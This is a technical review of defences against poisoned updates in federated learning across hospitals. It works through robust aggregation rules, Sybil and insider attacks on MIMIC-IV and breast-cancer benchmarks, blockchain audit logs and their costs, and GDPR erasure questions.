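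Suppose five participants report changes to one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10, and the last report is false. The mean is −1.16, so one participant has reversed the direction of training. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every fixed weighted sum has this weakness. A single participant who knows the other updates can make the result anything at all. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything.)

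**The coordinate-wise median** sorts the reported values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, which here is 1.0. If the participant who reported 1.2 also switches to −10, the median is 0.9, still an honest value. If a third participant does the same, the sorted list is −10, −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0 and the median is −10. The median equals an honest value or lies between two of them as long as fewer than half the reports are false, but once more than half are false, the attacker can choose the median.

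**The trimmed mean** drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the original example, dropping one value from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.0. The fraction must be large enough to remove the false reports. With two reports of −10, dropping one value from each end leaves −10, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of −2.7. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the rule for any fraction below one half at each end, so if three of five reports are false, no permitted fraction removes them all.

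**Krum** compares whole updates. If there are $n$ participants and the aggregator expects up to $f$ of them to be false, Krum gives update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and Krum ignores the rest. With five participants and $f = 1$, each score uses two neighbours. The report of 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while −10 scores 118.81 + 121 = 239.81. (The report of 1.1 also scores 0.02, and Krum breaks ties by participant number.) But if three participants send −10, each has two neighbours at distance zero, so their score is 0 and Krum selects −10. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require $n > 2f + 2$. Under that condition, every false update's score includes its distance to at least one honest update, so false updates cannot get a low score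 just by resembling one another.

**Norm clipping** shortens any update longer than a set limit and leaves its direction unchanged. Tertulino and colleagues set the limit at the median length in each round. In the example, the lengths are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, so the limit is 1.1. Clipping turns −10 into −1.1 and 1.2 into 1.1, and the mean becomes 0.6. The false report still affects the mean, but no more than an honest one can. If three of the five reports are −10, the median length is 10 and clipping does nothing.

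**FoolsGold**, which Fung and colleagues designed against Sybils, penalises participants whose updates are too alike. It adds up each participant's updates over all the rounds so far and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A participant's weight starts as 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else. If two Sybils have a similarity of 1 with each other, and an honest hospital has a similarity of 0.3 with both, the Sybils get a weight of 0 and the hospital would get 0.7. FoolsGold then reduces the hospital's penalty, because its highest similarity is only 0.3 times theirs. It multiplies the hospital's 0.3 by 0.3, giving 0.09 and a weight of 0.91. Finally, it rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1, so that an attacker cannot gain from many Sybils that each keep a little weight.

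FoolsGold doesn't need the number of attackers as an input, and in one of Fung and colleagues' tests it withstood 990 Sybils with only ten honest participants. But an attacker with only one identity resembles no other participant, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold does not stop such an attacker. They suggest combining it with a variant of Krum.

All five rules need to compare individual updates, or at least their lengths, which secure aggregation hides.

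### Why half is the limit

Even a cleverer rule can't reliably survive a Sybil majority if it uses only the numbers that participants send. Suppose ten participants send 1 and ten send −1. The list is the same whichever ten are honest, so the rule must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put numbers on how the problem grows. They measure a rule by its worst case: the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For any rule, this ratio is at least

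$$\frac{f}{n - 2f}.$$

With ten honest hospitals, the bound is 0.25 for two Sybils, 1 for five and 9 for nine. At ten Sybils the bound's denominator is zero and no rule has a finite guarantee. A rule can work beyond that point only by assuming something about how Sybils behave, as FoolsGold does.

The guarantees are weaker for hospitals even when fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both assume in their proofs that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, but hospitals with different patients do not.

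### Ten simulated hospitals and up to fifteen fake ones

The MIMIC-IV data contained 546,028 admissions of 223,452 adults, and 11,801 of the admissions (2.16%) ended in death. Tertulino and colleagues divided the admissions at random into ten simulated hospitals, using a method that makes the hospitals unequal. In the split they describe in detail, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions, and mortality ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. Because all the admissions came from one hospital system, the simulated hospitals did not differ in the other ways that separate institutions do, such as how staff code diagnoses.

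The model was a small neural network with 4,225 parameters and seven input variables: age, sex, race, insurance, the first unit the patient entered, and the numbers of diagnosis and procedure codes. The code counts are complete only at discharge, so the model could not warn a doctor about a patient still on the ward. It also raised many false alarms. In one run it flagged 1,839 of the 2,360 patients in the test data who died, but also 17,906 who survived. Tertulino and colleagues present it as a benchmark for attacks, not a clinical tool.

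Without an attack, the federated model reached an AUC of 0.869 after 100 rounds. Training on the pooled records gave 0.876, and hospitals that trained alone averaged 0.852. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Tertulino and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.954, which they later replaced.

The attack experiments ran for 50 rounds. At round 10, the researchers added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of participants. Each Sybil declared as many records as the average hospital. They tried three strategies:

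- **Identical Sybils** all sent the same list of random numbers.
- **Varied Sybils** each added their own noise to that list.
- **Label-flipping Sybils** trained like honest hospitals on 5,000 real records, but with deaths and survivals swapped. This attacker needs access to records of similar patients.

The researchers configured the trimmed mean and Krum, the rules they compared with the median, for the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule allowed. A real federation would have to guess this number, and overestimating it weakens the guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that, by the measure Bareilles and colleagues use, a rule built to withstand four attackers among ten hospitals cannot guarantee a ratio below 0.67 even if all ten are honest.

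### Results as the Sybils multiplied

Against identical Sybils, plain averaging fell to an AUC of 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum kept their normal accuracy up to five Sybils, with the median at 0.892. With ten, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score (AUC 0.500), and Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than guessing. Norm clipping still scored 0.880 with ten Sybils, but only because the software used the lower of the two middle lengths among the 20 participants, which belonged to an honest hospital. With 15 Sybils, norm clipping fell to 0.435. FoolsGold scored 0.888 at every share of Sybils.

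The label-flipping Sybils are a more realistic test, because their updates are about as long as honest ones:

| Rule | AUC, 5 Sybils (33%) | AUC, 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credentials and averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

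An AUC of 0.113 is more dangerous than guessing, because the model still separated patients who died from those who survived almost as well as before, but ranked those who died among the patients at lowest risk.

FoolsGold looks like the best of the content-based rules until the Sybils vary their updates. If the noise is $\sigma$ times as large as the shared list, the expected similarity between two Sybils is

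$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, the similarity among the Sybils was still 0.92, and FoolsGold caught them. With $\sigma = 1$, it fell to 0.5. The honest hospitals were more similar to one another than that, because they were all learning the same things about which patients die, so FoolsGold treated them as the Sybils. Only five Sybils took part, a third of the participants, but their share of the total weight rose from about one third at round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

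Tertulino and colleagues left out an optional step in Fung and colleagues' design of FoolsGold, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. In Fung and colleagues' experiments, a noise attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared every parameter and failed when it compared only the most important ones, fewer than a tenth of the total. But that attack worked by adding noise to parameters that did not matter, whereas Tertulino and colleagues added noise to all of them, so the missing step might not have helped.

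No single noise level defeated every rule. With ten Sybils and $\sigma = 1$, Krum still scored 0.897 because the noise had spread the Sybils far apart. With $\sigma = 0.1$, Krum and FoolsGold both withstood the attack, but the median fell to 0.500. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which rule the federation uses.

Under TBFL, the registry rejected all 385 attempts by Sybils to authorise themselves during training and all 15,785 of their hashes. Accuracy was the same as without an attack, whatever the Sybils sent. This follows from the design, since the aggregator discards any update whose hash the registry has not admitted. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other rules, which had no honest issuer to rely on. The experiments are better evidence that the software works as described. Forged, borrowed, expired and revoked credentials all failed, although the researchers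 tried most of these attacks only once on their local system.

### When the attacker has a credential

The registry checks a hospital's identity but not its data. To measure the consequences, Tertulino and colleagues removed the Sybils and had the largest one or two hospitals train on their own records with the labels swapped. These insiders had valid credentials, sent updates that matched their hashes and declared their true record counts, so they passed every check.

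| Hospitals that swapped labels | Credentials and averaging | Credentials and median |
|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| The two largest | 0.411 | 0.893 |

The results averaged in the first column varied widely between runs. With one insider, two of the three runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, almost undamaged, and the third at 0.480. With two insiders, the runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. A federation that came through one such attack with little damage could therefore still be badly damaged by another.

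The median held because the two insiders were a minority of the ten hospitals and it counted each hospital once, whereas averaging gives large hospitals more weight. The median needs an honest majority. Credentials help protect that majority because an attacker has to corrupt real hospitals one at a time, rather than create fake identities (Sybils) until they outnumber the honest hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues recommend combining credentials with the median by default. The combination also scored 0.893 against 5, 10 and 15 identical Sybils.

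The median had slightly better overall accuracy than averaging even without an attack, though most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped training earlier. But an overall AUC does not show whether the median ignored a particular hospital, and Malkani's results from real institutions suggest that it often gives the least influence to the most unusual one.

The insider test was also mild. At most two hospitals attacked, and they did not target a particular group of patients or lie about their size. Tertulino and colleagues cite earlier work in which a minority of attackers defeated robust rules with carefully optimised updates.

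All ten hospitals took part in every round of the study. When hospitals can miss rounds, the honest ones must be a majority of those present in each round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. If three of ten hospitals are corrupt and four honest ones miss a round, the corrupt hospitals make up half of the six that remain. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) notes that when a round has a corrupt majority, no robust rule can reliably separate honest from false updates using that round's updates alone. A federation that relies on the median should therefore skip rounds with low attendance.

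### What the ledger costs

Every transaction on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, uses an amount of computation and storage measured in gas, and the sender pays for the gas in the network's currency, ether. Registering one hash used 46,873 gas, so a round with ten hospitals used 468,730. Tertulino and colleagues assumed a price of 20 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and $3,000 per ether:

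$$468{,}730 \times 20 \times 10^{-9} \times \$3{,}000 \approx \$28.$$

At that rate, 100 rounds cost about $2,800. On a rollup, which processes transactions off the main network and posts compressed records to it, a round would cost about $0.14 at 0.1 gwei, excluding the fee for posting the data. These figures depend heavily on the assumed prices. At 1 gwei, a round on the main network would cost only $1.41.

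Ethereum's planned Glamsterdam upgrade will adjust the price of creating and accessing stored data to reflect the work involved, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). On a test network that already uses the new prices, Tertulino and colleagues found that registering a hash took 33% more gas, which would raise the cost of a round from $28 to about $37. The main network had no date for the upgrade as of 27 November, according to EconoTimes's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

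Registering a hash took about 0.05 seconds on a local machine, compared with five seconds of training for each hospital in each round. On public test networks, registration took about 1.2 seconds on a rollup and 10.6 seconds on Ethereum.

Hospitals could get the same protection against Sybils without a ledger. The issuer could sign ordinary digital certificates, like those that identify websites, and the aggregator could refuse anyone without one, with almost no overhead. Tertulino and colleagues agree that this is simpler when all the hospitals trust one operator. Their proof already assumes an honest aggregator, so keeping Sybils out does not depend on the ledger. The ledger does let every member see whom the registry admitted and when, without relying on the operator's files, and it lets several aggregators share the same list. Whether that justifies using a ledger depends on how much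 the hospitals distrust the operator.

### What the public record reveals about hospitals

On a public blockchain, outsiders can read the record too. The ledger never contains patient records or model parameters, but it shows every authorisation, revocation and admitted hash, with the address responsible and the time. Addresses don't name hospitals, so members need a list of which hospital owns which address to audit the record. If that list leaks, or someone works out who owns a single address, anyone can see when the hospital joined, which rounds it took part in and whether the issuer ever revoked its credential, and nobody can delete this history.

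TBFL hashes each update without mixing in a random number, so anyone with a copy of an update can hash it and confirm which hospital sent it. This helps an investigator trace a poisoned update, provided that someone has kept the updates, since the ledger holds only their hashes. It equally helps someone who has stolen an update learn which hospital's patients it came from.

The public record also omits failed attacks. Software normally tests a transaction before sending it, and the Sybils' submissions failed that test, so they never reached the ledger and cost the attacker nothing. A record that shows no attacks is therefore not evidence that no attacker has tried to join.

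Tertulino and colleagues released code for a zero-knowledge proof of membership but did not evaluate it. The proof is meant to let a hospital show that it has a credential without revealing which hospital it is. A private ledger that only members can read would keep the list from outsiders, but they did not deploy one, and the hospitals would have to run it themselves.

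## Screening updates and logging them on a blockchain: FedSecure-Chain

Credentials identify who sent an update, and the median limits the influence of a few bad ones, but neither shows which hospital sent a poisoned one. FedSecure-Chain, from Alruwaili and Moulahi's *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (2026), tries to do this. The aggregator screens each update, combines those that pass using a robust rule, and logs hashes and trust scores on blockchains so an auditor can later trace a faulty model to its sources. The published evidence that it works is weak. Alruwaili and Moulahi call some of their figures "adjusted" or "expected", and one of their main screening rules could not produce the detection rate they report if two of the ten participants were attackers.

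### Screening for updates that disagree

The similarity screen compares directions. The aggregator averages all the updates and computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each update and that average. It flags participant $i$ if

$$s_i < \mu_s - 2\sigma_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that round. Suppose nine honest hospitals score 0.9 and one attacker scores −0.9. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the limit is −0.36 and the aggregator flags the attacker. FoolsGold penalises updates for being too alike, whereas this rule flags them for being too different, so it can also flag an honest hospital with unusual patients.

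Alruwaili and Moulahi list three more distance measures. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how parameters vary together. Its standard formula requires more updates than parameters, but their study had ten updates of about 15,000 parameters each, so the formula would need to be modified.

Spectral screening is aimed at attackers who act together. The aggregator gives every pair of updates a similarity $S_{ij}$, which is close to 1 if the updates are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. It then treats the participants as a network with links of these strengths. Any way of dividing the network can be written as a list of numbers $x_i$, one per participant, with a cost of

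$$\sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

The eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian are a standard set of ways to divide the participants. Each eigenvalue measures how much its division separates similar participants rather than dissimilar ones.

Alruwaili and Moulahi flag participants who feature strongly in the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which appears to be backwards. Suppose three honest participants have a similarity of 1 to one another, and an attacker has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The eigenvector that separates the attacker from the others has an eigenvalue of 0.4. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue, 3.1, separate honest participants from one another and don't involve the attacker. The rule as described would therefore flag honest hospitals, although the software may work differently.

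To reduce false alarms, the aggregator can require several detectors to agree before it flags a participant. It then combines the remaining updates using Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or a vote on signs. The vote counts only whether each participant would raise or lower a parameter, so a change of −10 has no more influence than a change of −0.1.

### A tree of hashes and two ledgers

The aggregator hashes each update together with the round number and the participant's identity. Logging ten hashes separately would take ten transactions, so the aggregator combines them in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. The root is recorded on Ethereum and is 32 bytes long however many participants there are.

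With four hospitals, the root is

$$H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big).$$

The third hospital can show that its update is in the log if it has $h_4$ and the combined hash of $h_1$ and $h_2$. It hashes its own update, works up the tree and compares the result with the published root. With 1,024 hospitals it would need only ten other hashes.

A match proves that nobody has changed the update since the aggregator logged it. This is useful when a model starts to fail, because the aggregator cannot quietly replace an old update before an investigator asks for it. But a match is no evidence that the hospital's data were sound, and it does not show that the aggregator used the update in the shared model.

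Only the aggregator can write to FedSecure-Chain's log, whereas hospitals in TBFL register their own hashes. If the aggregator alters an update on arrival and logs the altered version, the hospital can see that its own hash is missing from the tree. It cannot prove this to an outsider, however, because hospitals do not sign their hashes in this design.

Alruwaili and Moulahi argue that an attacker would have to get past the screening, overwhelm the robust rule and alter the blockchain all at once. But an attacker whose update passes the screening and shifts the model has succeeded without altering the blockchain.

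The trust scores go on a second, private ledger, built with Hyperledger Fabric, which only approved members can use. A participant loses 0.1 when the system penalises it and gains 0.05 when it behaves well. If the program simply adds and subtracts these amounts, a participant that the aggregator flags in a share $p$ of rounds changes its score by an average of

$$0.05(1-p) - 0.1p = 0.05 - 0.15p$$

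per round. The score therefore falls over time only if $p$ is more than a third. An attacker who poisons one round in four would gain trust in the long run even if the aggregator caught every attempt. An honest but unusual hospital that the aggregator wrongly flags every other round would steadily lose trust. Recording the scores permanently does not correct such mistakes.

### Results on 86 test samples

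Alruwaili and Moulahi tested the system on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 569 tumour samples, each with 30 measurements and a label of benign or malignant. They used 397 samples for training, 86 for validation and 86 for testing. Ten simulated participants shared the training samples unequally, averaging about 40 each, and trained a small neural network for ten rounds. Without an attack, the model was 94.2% accurate, compared with about 97% for a model trained on pooled data.

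In the undefended runs, 20% of participants were malicious. In the "Byzantine" attack in the table, malicious participants send distorted updates, such as reversed and enlarged ones. Precision is the share of flagged participants who were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that the system flagged.

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Precision | Recall |
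|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Similarity and Krum | 82% | 92.8% | 48% | 12.0% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Byzantine | Spectral and Krum | 75% | 91.3% | 65% | 18.2% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Backdoor | Similarity and median | 84% | 93.1% | 42% | 15.4% | 0.79 | 0.87 |

With 86 test samples, each one accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Against label flipping, the defence therefore corrected about nine answers and came within about one answer of the result without an attack. Alruwaili and Moulahi acknowledge that the dataset is small and call their work a proof of concept.

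The comparison also omits what a hospital would most need to know. There are no separate results for screening and robust aggregation, so Krum or the median may account for all of the protection. Each attack was tested against a different pair of defences, but a federation has to choose its defence before it knows the attack. The label-flipping attackers marked benign tumours as malignant, which leads to false alarms. The reverse would be more dangerous, because the model would learn to miss cancers.

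Label flipping also did surprisingly large damage. Two average participants together hold about 80 training samples. If the attack setting of 0.3 is the share of labels flipped, they falsified at most about 24 of the 397 labels, yet accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that, by Alruwaili and Moulahi's own account, the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values between 30% and 70%". On a charitable reading, they tuned the attacks until a realistic share succeeded, which is a legitimate way to set up a test. The success rates without the defence would then be settings chosen for the test, but the reductions under the defence could still be genuine results.

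Alruwaili and Moulahi write that "we adopt expected detection scores", with precision between 0.70 and 0.90 and recall between 0.75 and 0.95. Detection scores should come from counting which participants the system flagged. If the researchers instead used values they expected, the table only restates their expectations. All six scores lie within the stated ranges, and their standard deviations add no support unless they come from real measurements. The precision and recall scores therefore provide almost no evidence for the system. The accuracy figures are the best evidence for it because Alruwaili and Moulahi do not describe them as adjusted, but they need to be replicated from the raw results.

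### Why the similarity screen misses a pair of attackers

The reported recall of 0.90 also conflicts with the similarity rule. Suppose eight honest hospitals have a similarity of 0.9 and two attackers have 0.1. The mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the limit is 0.74 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.10. The rule flags only scores below the limit, so it misses both attackers, who are exactly at it. If both attackers drop to −0.9, the limit drops to −0.9 as well. The two attackers can't fall below the limit together because their own scores increase the standard deviation.

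Cantelli's inequality shows that this is true of any set of scores. The share of a list that lies at least $t$ standard deviations below the mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+t^2}.$$

For $t = 2$ the maximum is one fifth, or two participants in ten. This happens only in the situation above, where the two have the same score and the other eight all share another, which puts the two exactly two standard deviations below the mean. The rule flags only participants who are more than two standard deviations below the mean, so it can flag at most one of ten in any round. With two attackers, its recall can't exceed 0.50.

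A recall of 0.90 would mean flagging an average of 1.8 attackers per round, and a precision of 0.84 would bring the total to about 2.1 flags. Alruwaili and Moulahi do not say whether an update that Krum passes over counts as detected. If all nine updates that Krum ignores counted as flagged, the precision would be at most 2/9, or 0.22, so this alone doesn't explain the figures. They might have counted an attacker as caught if the system flagged it in any of the ten rounds. They also don't state the share of attackers with the defended results, but even a single attacker would not reconcile the scores with the rule. There would then be 0.9 correct flags per round out of at most one flag, so the precision would be at least 0.90, not 0.84.

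Large updates can defeat the similarity screen in another way. In one version of the Byzantine attack, the attacker reverses its update and multiplies it by five. If eight honest hospitals each send 1 and two attackers each send −5, the average is −0.2, which points in the attackers' direction. The honest hospitals then have a similarity of −1 to it and the attackers have 1. The limit is −2.2, below the lowest possible cosine, so the rule flags nobody. Alruwaili and Moulahi used spectral screening against this attack, but the rule they describe for that screening has the problem with eigenvalues explained above.

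### What logging costs

Alruwaili and Moulahi estimate that a transaction on Ethereum uses 90,000 gas at 20 gwei and costs about $0.05. The arithmetic gives

$$90{,}000 \times 20 \times 10^{-9} = 0.0018 \text{ ether}.$$

Elsewhere they convert 0.007557 ether to $15.11, which implies a price of about $2,000 per ether. At that price, the transaction would cost about $3.60, or 72 times their estimate.

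Their measurements show a similar cost. Four transactions used 377,856 gas, an average of 94,464, or about $3.78 each. They divide the total cost by ten training rounds to get $1.51 per round, but their design requires a transaction every round, so the cost per round should be $3.78. At that rate, 100 rounds would cost about $378, which is still small for a hospital federation. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed for TBFL, a Merkle root would cost about $5.70 per round, compared with $28 for ten separate hashes.

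The reported delay of about 0.1 seconds on Ethereum also probably understates how long hospitals would wait. TBFL's registrations took 10.6 seconds on a public Ethereum test network. The shorter time may come from a local simulation or cover only sending the transaction.

The two ledgers also disagreed. Alruwaili and Moulahi found missing entries and mismatched hashes, which they present as a reason to keep both ledgers. But they don't describe any attack on the logs in this test, so ordinary faults may have caused the discrepancies. If ordinary faults can cause mismatches, an auditor can't treat a mismatch as proof of tampering.

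### A permanent log and the right to erasure

FedSecure-Chain gives up some privacy when it screens updates. The aggregator has to read each update separately to compare directions and distances, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation. Putting hashes on a ledger doesn't stop the aggregator from trying to reconstruct patient records from the updates. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what a result can reveal about one record, but Alruwaili and Moulahi leave it to future work.

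The log also creates a legal problem because it is permanent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, advises on how this applies to blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land (2026), the board adopted the current version, numbered 2.0, on 7 July 2026, after consulting on one from April 2025.

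The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, but the guidelines do not discuss federated learning, so a hospital must first ask whether its updates are personal data. The answer may depend on who holds them. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation allow the same data to be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. So a logged hash could be personal data for the aggregator, which can match it to an update, but anonymous for a stranger who reads the ledger.

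Like TBFL, FedSecure-Chain does not mix a secret random number, called a salt, into each hash. If the hashes are personal data, this is a weakness, though it would be easy to fix. The EDPB advises that unsalted hashes generally do not give enough protection on a public blockchain. The Merkle root reduces the risk, since someone with a stolen update cannot check it against the root without other hashes from the tree. But someone who also has those hashes can confirm which hospital sent the update.

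The EDPB wants organisations to plan for erasure from the start, and it does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. An organisation can keep the data off the chain and record only a salted hash or a commitment. To erase the data, it deletes them along with the salt or the random number used in the commitment. The entry stays on the ledger, but nobody should be able to link it to a person any more.

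Erasing an update this way also makes it impossible to audit, because nobody can check the hash without the update. A federation therefore has to decide how long it needs to be able to investigate a model, and justify keeping the updates for that long.

Adding a later entry that cancels an earlier one would probably not be enough for erasure. The EDPB accepts this for some corrections, but for erasure it requires that the remaining data no longer identify the person. Rijo reports in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (2026) that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about a man's entry in a paper baptism register. In the adviser's opinion, crossing out an entry does not erase it if people can still read it. The court had not yet ruled.

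The EDPB also advises organisations to prefer blockchains that restrict who can take part, and to use public ones only if the purpose requires public access. FedSecure-Chain uses both kinds and treats the public one as authoritative. A hospital federation that only members and inspectors need to audit could drop Ethereum and keep the private ledger. However, a small group of hospitals could more easily agree to rewrite a ledger they run themselves.

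Trust scores usually describe hospitals, and the GDPR protects only people. But if a participant is a patient's wristband or a doctor who practises alone, its identifier may point to a person. A permanent record of a low trust score for that participant could then be personal data too.

### PoCQ: evidence without a central server

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, remove the central aggregator and have participants check one another. Their system, Proof of Contribution Quality, publishes most of the evidence behind each decision, so nobody has to rely on one server's judgement. Each round works as follows:

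1. Every participant trains the model, then publishes a signed hash of its update and the length of the change in each of the model's four blocks of parameters. Nobody sees the updates until all the hashes are on the ledger, so an attacker can't adapt its update to the honest ones from that round.
2. The previous block of the ledger determines which four to six peers will check each update. Everyone can work out the assignments, and participants can't choose their own checkers.
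3. Each checker compares the update with the median of the others it holds, including its own. It votes to reject the update if at least two of the four lengths are more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median, or if the update points clearly against the median direction.
4. The checker publishes its vote with the numbers behind it. Any participant can recompute the test of lengths from the public record.

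An attacker can't hide by inflating a standard deviation, as in FedSecure-Chain, because the limits are fixed and the median hardly moves as long as attackers are a minority of a checker's group.

PoCQ also punishes proven violations more severely than suspicious updates. It permanently removes a participant for submitting an update that doesn't match its hash, resubmitting an old update, copying another participant's update, or casting a vote that contradicts the participant's own published numbers. An unusual update only lowers the sender's reputation and may lead to a temporary suspension, so an honest hospital with unusual patients can return. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before.

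Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ with 20 participants, four of them malicious, on images of colon tissue in nine classes. These are the results with non-identical data:

| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded | Honest updates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Reversed update | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| A Little Is Enough | 0.0% | 0.1% |

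The last three attacks use knowledge of the honest updates to keep poisoned ones within the normal range. Under A Little Is Enough, poisoned updates looked more normal than honest ones, with an average similarity to the median direction of 0.69, compared with 0.23. Abed and colleagues deliberately let these attackers see every honest update, which the real protocol would prevent. The damage was also small, with only four attackers. Average accuracy over the five attacks and a run without one was 76.8%, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging and 46.0% for Krum. Krum's result raises doubts about relying on it when hospitals' data differ, and FedSecure-Chain relies on it against two of its three attacks.

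All the poisoning attacks in these tests altered the updates directly. Abed and colleagues did not test participants who trained honestly on false labels, so the results give no direct evidence about an insider with corrupted records. PoCQ fails when attackers make up half the participants. When eight of the 20 participants reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%, but when ten did, it fell to 13.2% and the system rejected 96% of honest updates.

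The published evidence works best against dishonest checkers. PoCQ removed every participant that voted to reject all the updates it checked, even when nine of the 20 did so, and removed no honest ones. But the public record contains only enough information to check the length test. A checker could invent a direction score, and other participants could detect this only if the rejected participant challenged the vote. The checker would then have to disclose its own update and the others it had used for comparison.

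PoCQ therefore distributes updates among many peers instead of sending them all to one server. If each update goes to an average of five of the other 19 participants, each peer receives about 13 of a given hospital's updates over 50 rounds. Hospitals that distrust a central server may be no more willing to show their updates to competitors.

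## Checking models while they stay encrypted: SFPA and a multiparty hospital system

FedSecure-Chain and PoCQ can screen an update only if somebody reads it, which may expose patients' data. Two earlier health-care systems tried to avoid this by testing each hospital's model while it stayed encrypted. *Pocket Diagnosis* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tests models that diagnose heart and thyroid disease, and *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi, 2023) tests models that classify medical images. In both systems, the encrypted model classifies reference cases whose diagnoses are known, and the server drops it if it makes too many mistakes. The test is slow, but its main weakness is that somebody has to supply the reference cases, and it catches only the harm that shows up on them.

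### SFPA: testing an encrypted forest

SFPA, the system of Ma and colleagues, trains random forests. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a patient's data, such as whether blood pressure is above 140, until it reaches an output of 1 for disease or −1 for no disease. A forest averages the outputs of many trees. Hospitals can combine forests without averaging parameters, because the shared model contains all the accepted trees. Each hospital therefore trains only once.

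The hospitals encrypt their trees with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In SFPA's scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

$$E(a) \cdot E(b) = E(a+b).$$

A trusted key centre gives each hospital its own key and splits the secret part into two shares, one for the hospital and one for the cloud server that runs the federation, so neither can decrypt anything alone. The shared model uses a common key, with one share held by the cloud server and the other by every hospital and patient using the system.

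Most calculations need both share-holders. Suppose the cloud wants to convert an encrypted 140 from a hospital's key to the common key:

1. The cloud adds a random number, say 5,000, to the encrypted 140. It partly decrypts the result with its share and sends it to the hospital.
2. The hospital finishes the decryption, sees 5,140, encrypts that number under the common key and sends it back.
3. The cloud subtracts 5,000 from the encrypted number. It now has 140 under the common key and has never seen it.

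Similar exchanges multiply and compare hidden numbers. The cloud uses them to run encrypted reference cases through each encrypted forest. If $y_k$ is the true diagnosis of case $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the forest's average answer, a forest passes a test of 100 cases when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2 < 80.$$

When all the trees agree on a wrong answer, the error is 2 and its square is 4. A forest whose trees always agree can therefore misdiagnose 19 of the 100 patients and still pass. If 15 of the 100 patients have the same uncommon form of heart disease, the forest can miss all 15 and still pass.

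The cloud is supposed to learn only whether each forest passed. But in the published algorithm, whenever a patient's value is compared with a tree's threshold, the cloud learns which is larger, so it can follow each case's path through the tree.

Ma and colleagues assume that the cloud does not collude with any hospital or patient. This assumption matters because every patient has the same share of the common key, so a cloud that obtained it from one patient could decrypt the whole shared model.

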